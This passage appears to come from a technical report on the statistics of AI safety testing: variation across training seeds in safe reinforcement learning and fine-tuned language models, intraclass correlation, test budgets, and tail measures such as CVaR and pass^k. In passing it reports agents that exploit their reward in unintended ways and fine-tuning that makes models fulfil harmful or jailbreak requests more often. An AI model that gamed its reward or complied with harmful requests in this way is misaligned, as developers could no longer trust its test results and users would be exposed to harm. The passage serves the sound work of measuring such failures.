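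The first three seeds agreed by luck on two tasks: Reacher Reach, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target among hazards, and Point Push, in which the sphere has to push a block to a goal. With normally distributed scores, three seeds would give a narrower interval than all 20 in only about 3% of comparisons. Occasional failed runs make this much more common. Tomilin and colleagues found that on the hardest tasks an agent sometimes fails to learn a useful policy at all. If one run in ten fails, three runs will include no failures 73% of the time, while 20 runs will include none 12% of the time. Three agents with similar costs are therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent. A method that produces an unsafe agent one time in four will still produce three safe agents in a row 42% of the time.

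Results from a small number of seeds can hold up when more are added. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns from recorded data and checks the results by going from three seeds to six. Average costs stayed at safe levels and the trends largely held. This is reassuring about the averages, but even if all six agents were safe in every environment, the upper bound on the share of unsafe agents would be 39%.

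Researchers usually train so few agents because each run takes a lot of computing time, but faster simulators have shortened runs for some tasks. Tomilin and colleagues completed a PPO run of 500 million steps on Reacher Reach in 13 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 59 runs needed for a 5% bound would take about 13 hours.

### The same driving agent, trained again

CRAX measured average scores, while Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiments give the failure rates of individual agents. Their new method adds a reward bonus to PPO-Lagrangian. The bonus is based on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. They trained a second set of agents to test an adjustment to the bonus, but then found that the adjustment had never taken effect in this simulator, so the second set had accidentally repeated the first with the same effective settings.

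On the easy setting, which has light traffic and a small map, the eight agents from the two sets had catastrophe rates from 8% to 50%. Part of that spread comes from testing each agent in only 50 episodes. If every agent had the overall rate of 28%, chance would still give their measured rates a standard deviation of √(0.28 × 0.72 / 50), or 6.3 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 11.9 points. Variances from independent sources add, so the agents' true rates have a standard deviation of about √(11.9² − 6.3²), or 10 points. The same calculation gives similar results for the other settings.

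| Setting | Agents | Lowest and highest catastrophe rate | Overall rate | Observed standard deviation | Expected from 50 episodes | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 8% to 50% | 28.0% | 11.9 points | 6.3 points | 10.1 points |
| Medium | 10 | 6% to 44% | 24.6% | 11.6 points | 6.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Hard | 15 | 0% to 48% | 22.1% | 13.1 points | 5.9 points | 11.7 points |

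If all eight agents on the easy setting had the same true rate, a spread as wide as the observed one would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such experiments. Testing each agent in 1,000 episodes instead of 50 would cut the standard deviation due to chance from 6.3 points to 1.4, but the observed standard deviation would fall only from 11.9 to about 10.

The subtraction probably removes too much. All the agents drove through the same 50 scenarios, so an unusually difficult scenario tended to raise every agent's rate and added little to the differences between them. The figure of 10 points is also rough because it comes from only eight agents, though similar figures from the medium and hard settings, with 10 and 15 agents, make it more credible.

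Fixing the seed did not remove the differences, as Nagarajan and colleagues had also found. On the hard setting, four seeds appeared in both sets, and their catastrophe rate still differed by 11.5 points between the sets. Tetteh and Fleming advise anyone repeating their work to try to reproduce the averages across seeds and the reported intervals, because an individual training run may not come out the same way twice.

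Agents can also differ in safety because some do less than others. In the first set on the hard setting, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, and most of these came from two of the ten agents. Those two may have avoided collisions partly by driving very little. Developers who compare failure rates across seeds therefore also need to see each agent's task performance.

### Language models

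Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so researchers who repeat training usually repeat only the *fine-tuning*, in which a finished model learns from a smaller set of examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* with two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on each of two public collections of ordinary questions and answers without safety-related questions, using five seeds per combination. They then gave every model the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A second model graded the answers, and the harmfulness score is the share of requests it judged to be fulfilled.

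Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations, so that finding does not depend on the seed, but the size of the increase does. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes through one collection scored either 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. The other combinations varied less. Sampling the answers at random added to the variation in some cases, but scores also differed between seeds when each model always chose its most likely next word. Only training could account for that difference. The models are far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

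Changing the seed can have a large effect on one behavior and none on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs, differing only in the seed, of a 35-billion-parameter model. All three resulting models always wrote out their reasoning in Greek, as intended, but the share of answers that lacked the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Neither measure concerns safety, but stable task behavior across seeds is no reason to assume that refusals or tool use are equally stable.

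These experiments all start from a finished model, so they leave out the variation from *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) included it in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 25 data recipes, each a body of text with particular filtering and mixing choices, and took three models from separate pretraining runs for each recipe. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models with one billion parameters each. They collected 20 answers from every model to each prompt in a shared set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) and calculated how often each model failed to refuse. The variance of that rate across the 150 models divides as follows.

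| Source of the difference | Share of the variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

About half of the variance came from the developer's choices about data, and the other half from chance. If the developer keeps the recipe fixed, only the variance in the last two rows remains, and the post-training seed accounts for only 19 of those 51 percentage points. Repeating just the final stage of training would therefore reveal a little over a third of the variance between complete training runs. The intervals are wide enough that the true fraction could be quite different, and the shares depend on how varied the 25 recipes are. Still, the results suggest that studies like that of Fraser and colleagues understate how much two models trained separately from the start would differ.

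Many developers lack the computing budget to repeat even fine-tuning. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models both safe and helpful, states that retraining every model from several seeds exceeded the computing budget. It instead reports results from five sets of answers sampled from one trained version of each of two models. Harmlessness barely changed between sets, but the paper states that repeated sampling does not replace retraining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) presents a benchmark for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to bad behavior in unrelated areas. Its experiments use one seed for each combination of model and dataset, and the paper acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates miss the full variation between fine-tuning runs.

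### When only one model is released

Some developers will regard differences in safety between training runs as a problem for researchers. These developers release one model, and users never encounter the models that other seeds would have produced. If the released model has passed a thorough test of its own, it makes no difference to its users whether 5% or 50% of those other models would have been unsafe.

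In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measured variation between training runs separately from variation between repeated trials of one finished policy. They trained five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per task. An algorithm called SAC was more reliable than another, TD3, on every measure taken during training, including consistency across runs, yet the finished policies of both were among the less reliable ones. Consistency during training therefore does not guarantee that the finished agent will behave consistently, so even a large study of training runs cannot replace a test of the agent that people will use.

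The objection is weak because developers rarely release a model once and leave it alone, and each new version starts with no test episodes of its own. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. It withdrew one of them because of a problem it had not caught before launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

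The disagreement therefore depends on how the developer treats a new version. If every version has to pass the full test before release, claims about individual models are enough, and the share of unsafe runs is useful only for predicting how often a version will be rejected. If the developer tests an update lightly because earlier versions were safe, the developer is relying on a claim about the training method. Ten safe runs give limited support for that claim. With a uniform prior on the share of unsafe runs, the chance that at least one of the next five is unsafe is still 5/16, or 31%.

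Even that figure applies only to exact repetitions of the training, and an update usually changes the data or settings. Such changes can introduce problems that comparing seeds would not reveal. An update that starts from the same pretrained model does avoid the variation from pretraining, which was larger than the effect of the post-training seed in the experiments of Chang and colleagues.

Customers who fine-tune a model create further training runs that its developer may never see. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune one copy of GPT-4o-mini on one of their collections. The five copies they made were safer on average than the original, but their scores varied widely. According to the service's log, OpenAI evaluated each new model against its usage policies before the customer could use it. Checking every training run as a new agent in this way is the only approach that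 does not depend on how similar the runs are. Customers who download a model's weights and train it on their own machines have to run that check themselves.

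## Episodes that are not independent, and how to divide a testing budget

Episodes that share a policy form a group with similar results, so 1,000 episodes from each of ten robots provide less evidence than 10,000 independent ones. Episodes that share a task or prompt form groups too. A robot may face the same hazard layout many times, and a language model may receive twenty rewordings of one harmful request. A tester who pools all the episodes as if they were independent will overstate the evidence, sometimes by a factor of a hundred.

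### What another episode of the same agent is worth

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

τ² is again the variance between groups, such as training runs, and σ² is the average variance among episodes within a group. ρ is 0 if all agents have the same failure rate, and 1 if each agent either always fails or never fails, in which case a second episode of the same agent adds no information.

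As before, the average over k groups of m episodes has variance τ²/k + σ²/(km). If all km episodes were independent, the variance would be (τ² + σ²)/(km). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The *effective sample size* is the number of episodes divided by the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters. A confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22% wider. The next table applies the formula to ten training runs of 1,000 episodes each.

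| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Limit with unlimited episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 5,003 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 910 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 51.0 | 196 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 100.9 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

With ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 episodes give about as much precision as 99 independent ones. The limit in the last column is k/ρ, so only more training runs can raise it.

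Agents can differ in whether they are safe even when ρ is small. Suppose half of all agents fail in 2% of episodes and the other half never fail. If the limit is 1%, half of the agents are unsafe, yet ρ is only about 0.01. It is this small because, when failures are rare, nearly all of the variation in outcomes is between episodes of the same agent.

A tester can estimate the design effect from data by dividing the observed variance of the groups' failure rates by the variance that independent episodes would produce, a method set out in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025). For Tetteh and Fleming's eight driving agents on the easy setting, this ratio is about 3.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.05. The agents' 400 episodes therefore gave as much information as about 114 independent ones. ρ is similar on the medium setting and about 0.08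 on the hard setting. The tester should calculate the ratio separately for each setting, because pooling easy and hard traffic would count the known difference between them as correlation.

### Prompts and tasks as groups

Even the episodes of a single finished agent may share tasks or prompts. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines whom language models mention by name, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so for comparisons between kinds of prompt, the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent answers.

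The loss is larger when a program writes many test items from one source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and models tend to get all the questions from a rule right or all of them wrong. With ρ at about 0.90, the thousands of questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model that answers 75% correctly, the confidence interval widens from ±1.2 percentage points to ±7.5. When the analysis treats each rule as one observation, none of the four closest pairs of leading models differs significantly.

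Even a tiny ρ can matter when groups are very large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines differences between pairs of models on a benchmark with 14 subjects, averaging 859 questions each. The median ρ was 0.001, which still gave a design effect of 1.88. For one pair, whose difference came mostly from particular subjects, the design effect was 31.5.

Grouping can also make comparisons between models more precise. If every model answers the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers all their scores, and much of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts one score from another. The design effect above would then correct in the wrong direction, as *Who Gets Named* points out for its own comparisons.

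Some test reports don't contain enough information for any of these calculations. Kaur's example is Anthropic's description of Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and flagged four prompts. This gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of flagged prompts. Users receive individual responses, but the description doesn't give the number that were harmful, so their share can't be calculated. According to the description, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its samples, so repeated responses to a prompt were neither identical nor independent.

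### How many episodes per training run

A developer with a fixed budget can train many agents and test each briefly, or train a few and test each at length. Let a training run cost C and an episode c. A budget B then pays for k = B/(C + cm) runs of m episodes, and the variance of the average failure rate is

(τ² + σ²/m)(C + cm) / B

When this is multiplied out, two terms depend on m. One is proportional to τ²cm, which grows with m, and the other to σ²C/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

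m = (σ/τ) √(C/c) = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × C/c )

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the same formula for medical studies that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. The formula does not include the budget, so a developer with a larger budget should train more agents rather than test each one longer.

Suppose a training run costs $100, an episode costs 10 cents, and the developer has $2,000. The agents resemble the driving agents on the easy setting, with an average failure rate of 28% and ρ = 0.05. The formula gives √(19 × 1,000), or 138 episodes per run. The budget covers 17.6 runs with that many episodes each, so the developer could use 18 runs and cut each test to 111 episodes. The standard error in the table is the standard deviation of the estimated average failure rate.

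| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 99 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 196 | 3.2 points |
| 18 | 111 | 1,998 | 307 | 2.6 points |
| 19 | 52 | 988 | 278 | 2.7 points |

All four plans cost about $2,000. The best one uses a fifth as many episodes as the plan with ten runs but has a smaller error. Nineteen runs do almost as well as 18, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough for planning. However, the guess has to describe the spread between complete training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the spread between prompts measures something different.

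The formula minimizes the error of an average, and other claims require different plans. To bound the share of agents that fail more than 1% of the time, the developer needs to test each agent for longer. At the same prices, about 16 runs of 250 episodes are best. If no episode contains a failure, the 95% upper bound on that share is 19%, compared with 23% for 18 runs of 111 episodes and 26% for ten runs of 1,000.

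The more of the budget each training run uses, the more episodes it is worth testing per run. If a run uses a million times as much of the budget as an episode, the formula gives about 4,400 episodes per run at the same ρ. Episodes beyond the best number may add little precision. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) reports both variances for five simulated control tasks, measured over ten runs of ten episodes. These variances imply a ρ of 0.98 for a walking robot's score and 0.17 for a reaching arm's, the lowest of the five. Going from 10 to 100 episodes per run would cut the standard error by about 16% for the arm and 0.1% for the walker. These figures are for scores, and ρ is usually lower for rare failures.

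For a finished language model, the groups are often prompts, and trying a new prompt may use no more of the budget than repeating an old one. In that case, the best way to estimate the average is to try as many prompts as possible, once each. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* with 400 attempts and a variance between tasks five times the variance within them. Trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying ten tasks 40 times each.

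### Intraclass correlation in agent tests

In their main experiment, published in December 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues measured how consistently language-model agents perform when they repeat a task. They used all 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, which tests reasoning and the use of tools such as web search, and 50 questions from FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times. Another language model graded the answers, and attempts that ran out of time counted as wrong. The GAIA results for two models with web search were as follows.

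| GAIA questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ρ | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (53 questions) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| Level 2 (86 questions) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| Level 3 (26 questions) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

On FRAMES, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight agents. The most accurate of them, GPT-5 with search, had the lowest value.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as a sign of reliability, because it means an agent tends to get the same question right every time or wrong every time. They advise developers to trust an improvement in accuracy only if ρ rises too, but this advice does not carry over well to safety. An agent that always leaks a password in response to 1% of requests, and never to the rest, has a ρ of 1, while an agent that leaks it 1% of the time in response to any request has a ρ of 0. Both fail at the same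 rate, so neither is safer on average. The difference matters for planning the test, because repeating a request reveals nothing new about the first agent, whereas for the second a repeat is as informative as a new request.

The study recommends 8 to 16 trials per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because estimates of ρ stabilized at about those numbers. On level 3, GPT-4o's estimate fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Much of this drift comes from the formula. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate τ² by the variance of the questions' average scores, but with T trials each average still contains chance variation of σ²/T, which inflates the estimate when T is small. Given the final variances, this effect alone would produce 0.35 with eight trials and 0.33 with 16, close to the observed 0.34 and 0.32. Subtracting σ²/T is the usual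 correction, and with it fewer trials would probably be enough. The recommended numbers are meant for measuring consistency and do not show how many attempts are needed to bound a failure rate.

### The questions in the test or all questions like them

An interval also depends on whether the claim covers only the questions in the test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as NIST AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is its accuracy over the wider population of similar questions from which the set could have come.

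For n questions with T trials each, the two estimates have the same value but different variances:

- benchmark accuracy: σ²/(nT)
- generalized accuracy: τ²/n + σ²/(nT)

GPT-4o scored 22.7% on GAIA level 1, based on 3,392 attempts at 53 questions. The 95% interval is about ±0.9 points for accuracy on those 53 questions, and ±8.7 points for accuracy on questions like them. Pooling all the attempts as independent gives ±1.4 points, which is wrong for both purposes. Mustahsan and colleagues print that pooled formula in their methods, although the intervals in their results match the calculation that gives ±8.7 points.

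Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using simulations and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, explains that the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed benchmark without differing significantly over the wider population of questions.

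A safety claim usually needs the wider interval, because users will make requests that are not in the test. The narrower interval suits a regression test, in which a developer checks whether an update has changed the agent's behavior on a fixed list of known problems.

### Models that keep the groups

The effective sample size works well for the standard error of an average, but Kaur advises against using it in the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. The formula for that bound requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number. The design effect also matches only the variance of the data, while the probability of a clean test depends on the full distribution of failure rates across agents.

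A *beta-binomial* model is one way to describe that distribution. It assumes that each agent's failure rate comes from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that the agent's episodes are independent once its rate is fixed. The average failure rate is then a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). Suppose ten agents complete 1,000 clean episodes each and ρ is known to be 0.1. Different assumptions give very different 95% upper bounds on the average failure rate.

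| Assumption | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 episodes are independent | 0.03% |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1 | 0.7% |
| Effective sample size of 99 in the exact formula | 3.0% |
| Some agents never fail, the rest share one failure rate, and ρ = 0.1 | 3.4% |

The second and fourth rows have the same ρ, but their bounds differ by a factor of nearly five. The bound from the effective sample size is far too high if the beta-binomial model is right, and slightly too low if agents are of two kinds. A clean test can't show which model is right, or even estimate ρ, because every agent has the same observed rate of zero. The developer has to take ρ from earlier tests or justify it some other way. With no assumption about how agents differ, the bound is still the 26% calculated from ten safe agents.

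A *mixed-effects model* can handle several kinds of group at once. For a robot tested on a set of layouts, it might take the form

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β + u + v

where p is the probability of failure in an episode, β sets the overall level, u is an adjustment for the training run and v an adjustment for the layout. The model treats the adjustments as random draws from normal distributions and estimates the variance of each. Keller and colleagues used models of this type, and obtained narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages gave, at the price of more assumptions. The variances are informative in themselves. In the NIST summary, models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but they were more consistent from trial to trial on questions about tables than on questions about logical fallacies.

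A *hierarchical Bayesian* model adds prior distributions for the overall level and the variances. The *HiBayES* paper (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends such models for tests with fewer than 20 data points. Agent tests can be this small because one task can cost hundreds of dollars. The priors also keep the estimates finite when no episode fails, which an ordinary mixed-effects model cannot do.

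These models estimate each group's rate partly from its own data and partly from the other groups' data. This is called *partial pooling*. In the simplest version, the group's own average gets a weight of mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). One of Tetteh and Fleming's driving agents had catastrophes in 6% of its 50 episodes in medium traffic, while the average over all ten agents was 24.6%. With ρ at about 0.05, the agent's own result gets a weight of about 0.74, and the pooled estimate is about 11%. This guards against trusting an agent whose good result was luck. But pooling also lowers the estimate for the worst agent from 44% to about 39%, so a developer should not use a pooled estimate to clear an agent that has failed its own test.

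A tester who does not want to assume a distribution can use a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which resamples the data at every level of grouping and recalculates the average each time. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested this method in simulations based on agents that operate phone apps. Their data covered 387 task templates in 15 apps, with repeated attempts at each template under different conditions (stored data, screen design and starting screen). When the bootstrap resampled only the repeated attempts, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true average 17% of the time. This rose to 56% when the bootstrap also resampled the conditions, and to 95% when it resampled the task templates as well. D'Oro and colleagues kept the 15 apps fixed, so their intervals do not apply to other apps.

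The bootstrap needs enough groups to resample. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the bootstrap with the HiBayES models on an agent benchmark, using different amounts of data. The estimated benefit of extra reasoning varied four times as much under a bootstrap that resampled whole groups as under the Bayesian models. The Bayesian estimates are steadier partly because of their priors, which stabilize an estimate whether or not the priors are right. A developer with only a handful of training runs should therefore also report how the result changes under a different prior.

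## Summary scores and the worst runs

An average over training runs can look reassuring even when one run produced a very unsafe agent, and some common summary scores exclude that run. Researchers designed those scores to compare typical performance, where ignoring unusual runs is an advantage.

### Averages that resist outliers

Researchers running a benchmark study often train several agents on each of many tasks and then have to summarize the scores in a few numbers. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) compared ways of doing this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They first put all scores on a common scale. On Atari games, for instance, 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is that of an average human.

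- Mean: the average score over all tasks and runs.
- Median: the middle value of the tasks' average scores.
- Interquartile mean (IQM): the average of the middle half of all runs, with the lowest and highest quarters dropped.
- Optimality gap: the average shortfall below a target γ, usually 1. A run with score x contributes max(0, γ − x), so a very high score on one task cannot make up for a low score on another.
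- Performance profile: a curve that gives, for every score τ, the share of runs that score above τ.

A single task can dominate the mean. Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored more than 50 on the Atari game James Bond, which lifted their means far above their typical scores. The median has the opposite weakness, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing it. The IQM is a compromise that averages the middle half of the runs. In the Atari tests, it had much narrower confidence intervals than the median, and detecting a given improvement took far fewer runs. It is still a standard choice in studies such as *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026).

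### One bad agent in ten

Suppose a developer trains ten hazard-zone robots with the same method and knows their exact failure rates. Nine fail in 0.1% of episodes and one fails in 40%. The median is 0.1%, and so is the IQM, which drops the two lowest and two highest rates and averages the other six. The mean is about 4.1% and the worst run is 40%. If each robot ran 1,000 episodes, about 409 episodes would contain a failure, and 400 of those would come from one robot.

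The IQM would stay at 0.1% even if two of the ten robots failed every time. It can also rank two methods in the opposite order from the mean. If another method produces ten robots that each fail in 0.5% of episodes, its IQM is five times as high, but its mean is about an eighth as high.

A confidence interval may not reveal the problem either. Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals. Resampling the ten robots gives a 95% interval of 0.1% to 6.8% for the IQM, but for the median both ends are 0.1%. If the ten runs include no bad robot, no summary of them can reveal the risk.

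The safety results in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* show the same effect in practice. Its tasks include flying a drone through a vertical loop without rising above a three-meter ceiling and keeping a simulated vehicle in its lane. For each method, the paper reports the share of all episodes that were safe and the IQM of the ten agents' individual safety rates. CPO (constrained policy optimization) is an algorithm that limits average cost, and SAC-Lagrangian is the SAC counterpart of PPO-Lagrangian.

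| Task | Method | Safe episodes, all agents | IQM of the agents' safety rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | CPO | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Drone | SAC with a high fixed penalty | 99.9% | 100% |
| Lane keeping | CPO | 64.2% | 73.7% |
| Lane keeping | SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The figures for CPO on the drone task are consistent with seven agents that were safe in every episode and three that were safe in none. In that case, the IQM drops two of the three unsafe agents and two of the safe ones, which leaves five safe agents out of six, or 83.3%. The SAC-Lagrangian figures fit three agents that were always safe and seven that never were. The IQM therefore moves toward the result for most agents, and it overstates a method's safety only when most of its agents are safe. The difference between 99.9% and 100% matters little here, because that method's largest violation was four millimeters, compared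 with 2.4 meters for CPO.

Some studies have good reasons to use the IQM. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) deals with agents that earn reward in ways the designer did not intend. It averages the middle five of nine seeds because the scores are often heavy-tailed or fall into two clusters. This makes it easier to compare methods reliably, but if one cluster consists of agents that still exploit the reward, a reader interested in safety needs to know how large it is.

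### Measures that keep the worst runs

The simplest remedy is to report the worst run. The worst result tends to get worse as the developer trains more agents, so it isn't a fair way to compare a method with five runs to one with fifty. It also tends to overstate the worst agent's failure rate when each agent is tested on only a few episodes. If ten agents each have a true failure rate of 5% and the tester runs 50 episodes of each, at least one will have an observed failure rate of 10% or more about two-thirds of the time.

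The share of runs that meet a limit is less sensitive to a single extreme value. Nine of the ten robots meet a limit of 1%, and the exact binomial bound applies to that count. But a robot with a failure rate of 1.1% counts the same as one with a rate of 40%.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) also takes account of how bad the worst cases are. It is the average outcome over a stated worst fraction α of cases. For a cost C, where high values are bad,

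CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, integrating u from 1 − α to 1

where q(u) is the cost that a share u of the cases do not exceed. With 100 episodes and α = 10%, this is the average of the ten costliest episodes. Authors label the same tail in different ways. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies it by the quantile where it begins, so the worst 5% appears there as 95. A report should therefore state the fraction in words.

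CVaR across runs is the average failure rate of the worst agents that a method produces, while CVaR across episodes is the average cost of one agent's worst episodes. The summaries across runs for the ten robots are as follows.

| Summary of the ten failure rates | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% |
| IQM | 0.1% |
| Average excess over a 1% limit | 3.9 points |
| Mean | 4.1% |
| CVaR, worst half | 8.1% |
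| CVaR, worst fifth | 20.1% |
| Worst run | 40% |
| Share of runs within a 1% limit | 90% |

The average excess over the limit equals the optimality gap when the target safety rate is 99%. A performance profile would also show the bad robot, as one run in ten that is far from the others. But when a profile pools 26 tasks with ten runs each, one bad run moves the curve by at most 1/260, so a safety report should plot each task separately.

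These measures need more runs than the IQM because they use only a few of them. With ten runs, the worst 5% is half a run, so a 5% CVaR is just the worst run. There is also a 60% chance that none of the ten agents is among the worst 5% the method can produce, in which case the estimate will usually be too low. A developer who wants ten agents in a 5% tail has to train 200. Tail episodes are much easier to collect, since 1,000 episodes of one agent put 50 in the worst 5%. It therefore makes sense to use a larger fraction across runs than across episodes.

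*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports several of these measures for language-model agents: the worst run's score, the CVaR of the worst 20% of runs and the share of runs that score at least 0.9. It also subtracts the worst result at the hardest difficulty level from the average under ordinary conditions, to show how far performance can fall.

### The chance that every attempt is safe

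A person who relies on an agent repeatedly may care most about the chance that k attempts in a row are all safe. For one agent with failure rate p and independent attempts, this chance is (1 − p)ᵏ, as in a zero-failure test. The tester has to calculate it for each agent or task before averaging. If a robot is picked at random from the ten and run for 100 episodes, the chance of no failure is about 81%, because nine of the robots each have a 90% chance of no failure. Putting the mean failure rate of 4.1% into the formula would instead give 1.5%.

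Benchmarks for language-model agents call the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual estimate of pass^k from n attempts at a task, of which c succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This formula gives the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. If 19 of 20 attempts are safe, the estimated chance that ten are all safe is 50%. The formula assumes that the attempts are exchangeable, which is false if an earlier attempt changes files or accounts that a later one uses. If all 20 attempts are safe, the estimate is 100%, but the exact 95% lower bound on the chance that another 20 would all be safe is only 5%.

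*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested current models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success (58.31%) but second by the share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts (46.89%). If GPT-6 Astra had the same 58.31% chance of success on every task, it would complete almost none of them 20 times in a row, so its successes must be concentrated on particular tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that raising the single-attempt success rate to the power k gives the chance of k successes in a row only if attempts are independent.

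Pass@k and pass^k measure task success. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass@k as an optimistic bound on an agent's ability and pass^k as a pessimistic one. When the task is harmful, such as breaking into a server, pass@k is the cautious choice because an attacker who can try k times needs to succeed only once.

### Reliability during and after training

Chan and colleagues designed seven metrics that measure the spread and the tail of an agent's scores separately. They measure spread with the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the tail with CVaR.

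| Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Dispersion across time | IQR of the changes between successive evaluations in one training run, within a sliding window |
| Short-term risk across time | CVaR of those changes, which picks out the sharpest sudden drops |
| Long-term risk across time | CVaR of the *drawdown*, the drop from the highest score so far |
| Dispersion across runs | IQR across training runs at the same stage, after smoothing each learning curve |
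| Risk across runs | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Dispersion across episodes | IQR of one finished policy's scores |
| Risk across episodes | CVaR of one finished policy's scores |

Suppose an agent scores 10, 30, 25, 20 and 40 in five evaluations during training. The changes are +20, −5, −5 and +20, so the largest sudden drop is 5. The largest drawdown is 10, because the score fell from 30 to 20 between the second and fourth evaluations. Using changes instead of raw scores keeps steady improvement from counting as instability. To apply the metrics to failure rates or costs, a tester reverses the sign so that low values are bad.

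The dispersion across runs is zero for the ten robots because the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 0.1%. Only the risk metric detects the bad robot, which is why Chan and colleagues use both kinds of measure.

One procedure for comparing algorithms divides each metric by a measure of the algorithm's performance, ranks the algorithms on each task and averages the ranks. It then shuffles runs between two algorithms thousands of times to estimate how often chance alone would produce as large a difference in rank. It can show that one algorithm is more reliable than another, but the best-ranked algorithm may still be unsafe. To check an algorithm against a fixed limit, a developer needs the original metric values, without scaling or ranking.

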